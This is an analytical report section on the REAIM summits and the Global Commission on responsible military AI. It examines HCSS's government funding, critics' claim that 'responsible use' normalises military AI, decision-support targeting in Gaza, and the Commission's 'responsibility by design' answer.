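The absence of a new ban on autonomous weapons could reflect pressure from ministries, but disagreement among the commissioners would explain it equally well, since only five of the 17 are known advocates of strict limits. In *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission*, Izumi Nakamitsu (2025), the UN's disarmament chief, praised the report for red lines that included prohibiting AI from selecting and attacking targets autonomously. Her remarks made the prohibition sound firmer than it is, since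 it is not among the report's core recommendations.

The states at A Coruña later left out three of the report's five core recommendations, which counts against the idea that governments simply dictated it. If the hosts had written the Commission's advice, they would presumably have written advice that they and their guests were willing to take.

The Dutch government had its clearest influence before the commissioners began work, when it chose the question of how to develop and use military AI responsibly. Even if they were entirely free in how they answered, they would still be working on a problem that a foreign ministry had framed.

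### HCSS and its clients

HCSS is a private company whose managers own all of its shares. It lists Michel Rademaker and Tim Sweijs among those owners, so two of the three members of the Commission's secretariat owned part of a firm that does a lot of business with the Dutch government.

The main public dispute about that business began on 27 May 2023, when the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* published an article questioning HCSS's transparency. The dispute concerned HCSS as a whole, not GC REAIM. The parliamentary questions that followed did not mention the Commission, which the foreign minister had announced three months earlier.

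Members of parliament asked how much the government paid. The foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, answered in the Tweede Kamer (lower house) record *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FvD)* (2023). The foreign and defence ministries each paid half of a four-year framework agreement worth €2 million a year. HCSS shared the money with Clingendael, another Dutch think tank, and received about 40 per cent.

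The newspaper had put the agreement at €800,000 a year. When another member asked the ministers to confirm that figure for HCSS, they answered "no" and described the larger, shared contract. But HCSS's 40 per cent share of that €2 million contract is €800,000, so the newspaper's figure was about right for HCSS.

That was only part of HCSS's defence work. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FvD) aan de Minister van Defensie* (2023) includes a table of other research assignments, supplied by the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren. Its 17 entries are worth nearly €2.7 million in total and mostly cover work between 2019 and 2024, though HCSS could share the work with other organisations. The army paid €400,000 for a "knowledge platform" on unmanned systems, and the ministry's policy directorate paid €125,000 for a study of how to integrate people and technology. In June 2023,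 one defence employee was on secondment to HCSS, but nobody from the foreign ministry was.

Frank Futselaar of the Socialist Party asked whether the navy and coastguard had hired HCSS to push issues to the top of the political agenda. Minister Ollongren denied this on behalf of both ministries in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Futselaar (SP) aan de Ministers van Defensie* (2023). She said that HCSS did independent research to support policy and that the ministries did not pay firms to influence public opinion. She conceded that published research could become part of public debate. The government declined to create a compulsory transparency register for think tanks.

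In a statement on the day of the article, HCSS (2023) accepted that questions about its independence were fair but accused the newspaper of untruths and of not printing its side in full. It said it published about 95 per cent of its research, always naming the client, and promised a yearly list of clients.

HCSS kept that promise, and its disclosures have improved. The first list, *Client Overview 2022* (HCSS, 2023), covered clients that paid more than €10,000 and stated that national security or commercial confidentiality sometimes prevented disclosure. Under the standard terms HCSS (2024) adopted the next year, every paying client goes into the register. The terms also keep research content secret unless HCSS publishes it or agrees otherwise with the client.

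The latest list, HCSS's *Client Overview 2025* (2026), groups clients by how much they paid:

| Amount paid in 2025 | Clients relevant to military AI or REAIM |
|---|---|
| €500,000 to €2 million | Dutch foreign ministry; Dutch defence ministry |
| €100,000 to €500,000 | US Department of Defense; the defence arm of TNO, a Dutch research organisation |
| €50,000 to €100,000 | Microsoft; Korea Foundation |
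| €10,000 to €50,000 | NATO's military headquarters in Europe; NATO Defense College; British foreign office |

The American entry may be less compromising than it sounds. In HCSS's *Client Overview 2023* (2023), the equivalent payment came from the Pentagon's Minerva programme, which funded social science. No major weapons manufacturer appears in the 2025 list.

HCSS says that it is not beholden to any corporate or national interest and that outside auditors check its ethical standards. Its income still gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the two Dutch ministries. But the Netherlands chaired the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and drafted the text there, so a desire to please the Dutch foreign ministry would have given HCSS no obvious reason to keep binding rules out of the Commission's report.

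HCSS's relationship with its client more likely affects what HCSS chooses to question. A secretariat would find it awkward to suggest that its client's flagship initiative was a mistake, or that the client's armed forces should not buy the systems under discussion. The public record contains no example of HCSS suppressing such a point in the Commission's work, but it contains little that would reveal one. The client lists do not break payments down by project, so they do not show how much the foreign ministry paid for the secretariat. They also do not show what it asked for in return.

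## The objection that REAIM makes military AI normal

Critics argue that REAIM has governments working on how to use military AI responsibly before they have settled whether to use it at all. An army considering software that suggests people to strike could decide against using it. But if the army asks how to use the software responsibly, the possible answers concern testing, training and record-keeping, and rejecting the software is not among them.

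Critics argue that the phrase "responsible use" takes use for granted, so officials who meet to define it spend their time on safeguards. Each safeguard they agree on is also a step towards putting a system into service. Once an army has completed the steps, it can call its system responsible, and existing military practice becomes the standard for what is allowed. A treaty would not necessarily solve this problem, because a binding requirement to test targeting software would still assume that states were going to use it.

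Official language often fits the critics' description. In the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), officials praised Spain's leadership in "promoting the use of artificial intelligence in the military sphere" for peace and security. In their foreword to the Commission's report, the Dutch ministers hoped states could "reap the benefits of AI while mitigating its inherent challenges". The Commission's chair, Byung-se Yun, wrote that "we must be military AI-ready". These remarks are short, and the people who made them also discuss the risks, but none of the remarks presents staying out of military AI as an option.

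### What "responsible" leaves open

AutoNorms, a European research project on weaponised AI and international norms, took part in the first REAIM summit. Its post *'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain* reported the prevailing view there that military AI is here to stay, so states must find responsible ways to develop and use it. Participants agreed that responsibility mattered but not on what it required. Many officials implied that their own side's uses were responsible and that other countries' were not. AutoNorms warned that such a vague idea lets each state define responsibility for itself and offer a national declaration in place of common rules.

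Ingvild Bode, who led the project, and Anna Nadibaidze, one of its researchers, wrote *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework* before the Seoul summit. The paper called responsible AI a "floating signifier", a term whose meaning shifts with the interests of whoever interprets it. It quoted an American official who promised that Replicator, a Pentagon programme to produce large numbers of autonomous systems, would follow the department's "responsible and ethical approach". The Pentagon had its own AI principles before the summits began, so it did not need REAIM to provide this language.

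Bode and Nadibaidze's main worry is how military AI affects human decisions. When an officer acts on a software recommendation, the decision also reflects choices the officer cannot see, made by programmers and the workers who labelled the training data. They found that the responsible AI framework did not specify which forms of this arrangement are acceptable. But they credited the framework with covering more than autonomous weapons, and thought the problem deserved the kind of broad debate that REAIM offers. Their criticism that the framework is too imprecise to restrain anyone is milder than the charge that it exists to win approval for military AI.

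### Deciding when not to use AI

According to AutoNorms, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argued at the first summit that responsibility should include considering when not to use AI, especially in decisions about life and death. At another session, Stuart Russell, who later became a commissioner, asked whether states would use military AI responsibly. Russell said that if not, they needed to consider binding rules.

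Schwarz (2024) developed the argument in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance*, a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's humanitarian law blog. Schwarz gives three reasons why military AI systems are harder to govern than diplomats tend to assume.

The first is that the technology keeps changing. Drone systems reportedly need updates every six to 12 weeks to remain effective, and more complex AI systems probably need them more often. Any substantial update can break something that worked before, so the army has to test the system again, and in wartime it has little time to do so. Regulators see where the red lines should be only once a system is in use, and by then, Schwarz argues, they are managing risk.

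Schwarz's second reason is the money that venture capital funds have put into military technology startups, about $130 billion since 2021. Most startups fail, so investors need very large returns from the few that succeed, and they want defence ministries to sign contracts faster and take more risks. The investors also lobby and recruit former military and policy staff.

The third reason is that AI tends to spread. A system works better with more data and more connections to other systems, so its owner has a reason to extend it. Once it is everywhere, people stop asking whether they should use it and look for ways to use it more widely. Schwarz's example is targeting software that begins by recognising known targets and ends up "discovering" new suspects.

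The Commission partly accepts the first reason, which is the most concrete. Its report recommends repeating tests after significant updates, and testing more often when a system learns in use. Schwarz would add a procedure for leaving a system unused when an army has not had time to test it properly. The argument about spread describes a tendency that armies can resist, and the post does not measure how often they do.

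Software updates, investors and the demand for data would all push armies to use AI more widely even if no REAIM summit had ever taken place. Schwarz applauds the summits as "urgent and crucial", but thinks responsible military AI will remain a "chimera" unless governments are willing to go without AI when its risks exceed its benefits.

### Companies and hype at the summits

Campaigners object more directly to the summits themselves. The Seoul meeting included an exhibition of military AI, with products already on sale and others that the organisers expected to "revolutionise the military". Stop Killer Robots argued that this put first the concerns of the military, defence and technology industries, which have an interest in selling more automation. It responded to the summit's slogan, "Responsible AI for a safer tomorrow", by asking "safer for whom?" At A Coruña, the campaign said that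 protecting civilians must come before the "profit-driven interests" of arms developers, and warned that battlefield technology often ends up in policing and border control.

In 2026 the campaign also published a statement titled *On the Creeping Normalisation of Palantir in AI Governance and Security Spaces*. Palantir is an American software company whose products include Maven Smart System, a targeting and battle-management system that NATO has bought. In its summary of the statement, the campaign objects to Palantir's growing presence in "international forums" on security and AI governance but does not single out REAIM. The summary is therefore better evidence of a general concern than of Palantir's role at any particular summit.

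The summits have good reason to include companies. Companies control much of the data, software and computing infrastructure, and officials who never met them would struggle to write workable rules. Some companies also want clearer rules. According to AutoNorms, the chief technology officer of the Swedish arms manufacturer Saab asked governments at the first summit for more guidance because humanitarian law "is not precise enough". At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office held a closed-door discussion with company representatives, then launched voluntary guidelines for the industry (UNIDIR 2026).

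An exhibition is harder to defend on these grounds, because its purpose is to make products look attractive. *Military demonstrations as digital spectacles* (2025) examines how virtual presentations of decision-support systems, including one for a Palantir targeting system called TITAN, shape perceptions of war. A similar study could test the campaigners' claim by surveying visitors before and after a REAIM exhibition.

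*Artificial Urgency* (Just Security, 2026) criticizes what speakers said on stage at the third summit. It describes an opening panel that contrasted fast-moving AI with slow military procurement and recommended shortening the procurement process. Speakers elsewhere at the summit promoted "AI solutions" without saying what problem they solved. The article calls the fear of falling behind "fabricated" and points out that procurement is slow partly because engineers use that time to check whether a system is safe, fit for service and compliant with regulations.

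The author also thinks AI has yet to deliver on its inflated promises. That is hard to maintain about AI in general at the end of 2026, but the point about procurement still holds. A more capable system still has to work in the conditions where an army will use it, against opponents trying to deceive it, and only testing can show whether it does.

Perhaps the clearest example of normalisation at a REAIM summit is a remark by Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that he called the rule that a human must always trigger a weapon outdated, because it "is no longer true even for conventional weapon systems". This may be accurate, but it does not show that armies were right to stop following the rule. Ermert also mentions the need for regulations that define responsibility throughout the chain of command.

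The text that states endorsed at A Coruña included practical recommendations on testing and procurement, which a Just Security article welcomed. A ministry that followed these recommendations would probably buy AI more slowly than the opening panel wanted.

### Gaza and decision-support systems

Before the Seoul summit, Stop Killer Robots asked states to decide whether a real use of military AI, the reported AI targeting in Gaza, was acceptable. Israel's armed forces have used decision-support systems to identify and track targets faster. The Just Security article cites a June 2025 report in which the UN special rapporteur for the Palestinian territories described limited human oversight of these tools. The article counts the tools among the causes of the high civilian death toll. The Israeli military has said that its software only assists analysts, who must check each target independently.

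The author blames both the software and Israel's long-standing approach to intelligence and targeting. Better-designed software might misidentify fewer people, but it would not stop a commander from accepting many civilian deaths for each target.

GC REAIM devoted its main case study to decision-support systems and said armies reportedly use them widely in Gaza and the war in Ukraine. Much of the case study concerns human error. Operators may accept a recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias). A commander who sees the software's casualty estimate first may give too little weight to later information. With repeated use, officers may lose the ability to judge proportionality unaided.

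The case study describes these dangers well, but the commissioners do not judge whether the reported practice in Gaza was acceptable. The commission had no investigative powers and could hardly have established the facts of individual strikes, but it could have judged a type of conduct, such as approving a machine's human targets after a cursory check. The commissioners came close when they wrote that people might become "mere rubber stampers", but they then reassured readers that militaries have clear procedures for managing such risks.

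The summits have not settled the "whether" question, and other organisations have answered it by demanding a stop. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), published during the UN's June talks in Geneva, calls on companies and states to halt the supply of AI for the military "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. More than 200 organisations and individuals support the call, according to Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) told the UN Secretary-General that armed drones had already distanced people too far from the use of force and that AI would distance them further.

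### The Commission's defence of responsibility by design

The Commission first answers that military AI was normal long before REAIM. Its report lists many existing uses in a table. More than 40 states have deployed ship-defence guns that can detect and destroy incoming missiles autonomously, some since the 1980s. Israel has fielded the Harpy, a munition that finds and attacks radar systems by itself. Russia has developed a drone that can continue targeting after it loses contact with its operator. The table also covers uses that the Geneva talks leave out, from intelligence analysis to cyber defence.

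This is a strong reply to the claim that REAIM introduced armies to AI. It is weaker as a defence of particular uses, because a gun that shoots down missiles does not make software that recommends killing people any more acceptable. The commissioners did rank uses by how specifically military they are, how much harm a failure could cause, how far they rely on machine learning and how easily their errors spread to other systems. Command systems, intelligence, weapons and cyber operations came at the top, and recruitment software came near the bottom.

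The second answer is that good design can prevent harm, and GC REAIM gave examples. Designers can set moral limits outside which a system will not act. They can build in "defeaters", signals that give an operator grounds to question or override a recommendation. They can also have the software flag decisions where no option is clearly better and leave the choice to a person.

Responsibility by design also leaves some room for rejecting a system or a particular use of it. The first stage of the Commission's process is to define the rationale for a system and weigh the political, ethical and legal trade-offs. The commissioners want armies to reconsider a deployment after unexpected results, and they mention thresholds for prohibiting particular uses. This partly meets Schwarz's demand. But the commissioners did not set those thresholds, and an army that wants a system will usually be able to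 write a rationale for it.

The commissioners conceded that legal safeguards in the design cannot guarantee accurate operation, and they found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces harm to civilians. They cited two works to support their claim that AI-assisted targeting has repeatedly failed to meet humanitarian law, a 2021 legal chapter by a commissioner and a survey of national AI policies. Neither is a field study of strikes, so the evidence for these failures looks weaker than the wording suggests. The commissioners also did not show that their own design methods work in combat.

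HCSS has focused on putting the idea into practice. Sofia Romansky, the project coordinator, discussed the GC REAIM report on the podcast *Responsible Bytes*. The topics included how hard it is to integrate AI into military practice, how hard it is to reach consensus among very different participants, and human-centred design. The host, Zena Assaad, had advised the Commission and reviewed its drafts.

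The day before the A Coruña summit, HCSS and a Canadian think tank ran a workshop on dividing up responsibility at each stage of an AI system's life. HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) describes the chart they used, which shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Such a chart could help investigators after an unlawful strike. It also illustrates the critics' objection, because anyone filling it in must first assume that there will be a system.

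Several critics helped with the Commission's work. Bode and Jessica Dorsey sat on its expert advisory group. Dorsey, a lawyer, had questioned at the 2023 summit whether machine targeting was legal, and later reviewed drafts of the report. The commissioners also cited Schwarz, and they drew on Bode's work to argue that norms can grow from everyday military practice. That argument also supports the objection, because careless practice can spread in the same way as careful practice.

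### Whether the summits changed what armies do

The objection is that REAIM's language treats military AI as normal, and that the summits led armies to adopt AI sooner or more widely than they would have otherwise. The claim about language is well supported, since REAIM's documents mostly discuss how to use AI. None of the critics discussed here has measured the summits' effect on adoption.

The timing suggests that the summits mostly followed the adoption of military AI. The Pentagon started Project Maven, which led to Maven Smart System, in 2017, six years before the first summit. States also do not need REAIM's approval to keep using military AI. Neither the United States nor Israel, whose practice critics cite most often, endorsed the 2026 text. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* describes American forces feeding hundreds of targets into Maven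 for the first day of strikes on Iran that year.

A proper test would compare what participating states and similar non-participating states bought, and how they used it, before and after 2023. It would have to separate the effect of the summits from that of the war in Ukraine, which gave every defence ministry a much stronger reason to buy AI. Procurement files or parliamentary debates in which officials cited REAIM to justify a purchase would be more direct evidence. A ministry that cancelled or delayed a system because of a REAIM recommendation would be evidence against the objection.

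Claims that the process does good have the same weakness. HCSS presents the Pathways to Action's mention of the Commission's report as proof of a "direct contribution to advancing policy action". That mention shows that diplomats cited the report, but not that an army changed anything.

The best lead so far on whether REAIM normalises military AI is that African officials partly credited its regional consultations for their countries' new military AI strategies. If they are right, the process changed policy in states that had few AI systems to begin with, where normalisation would matter most. The strategies could restrain purchases or prepare for them, and it will take a few years of budgets to show which they have done.
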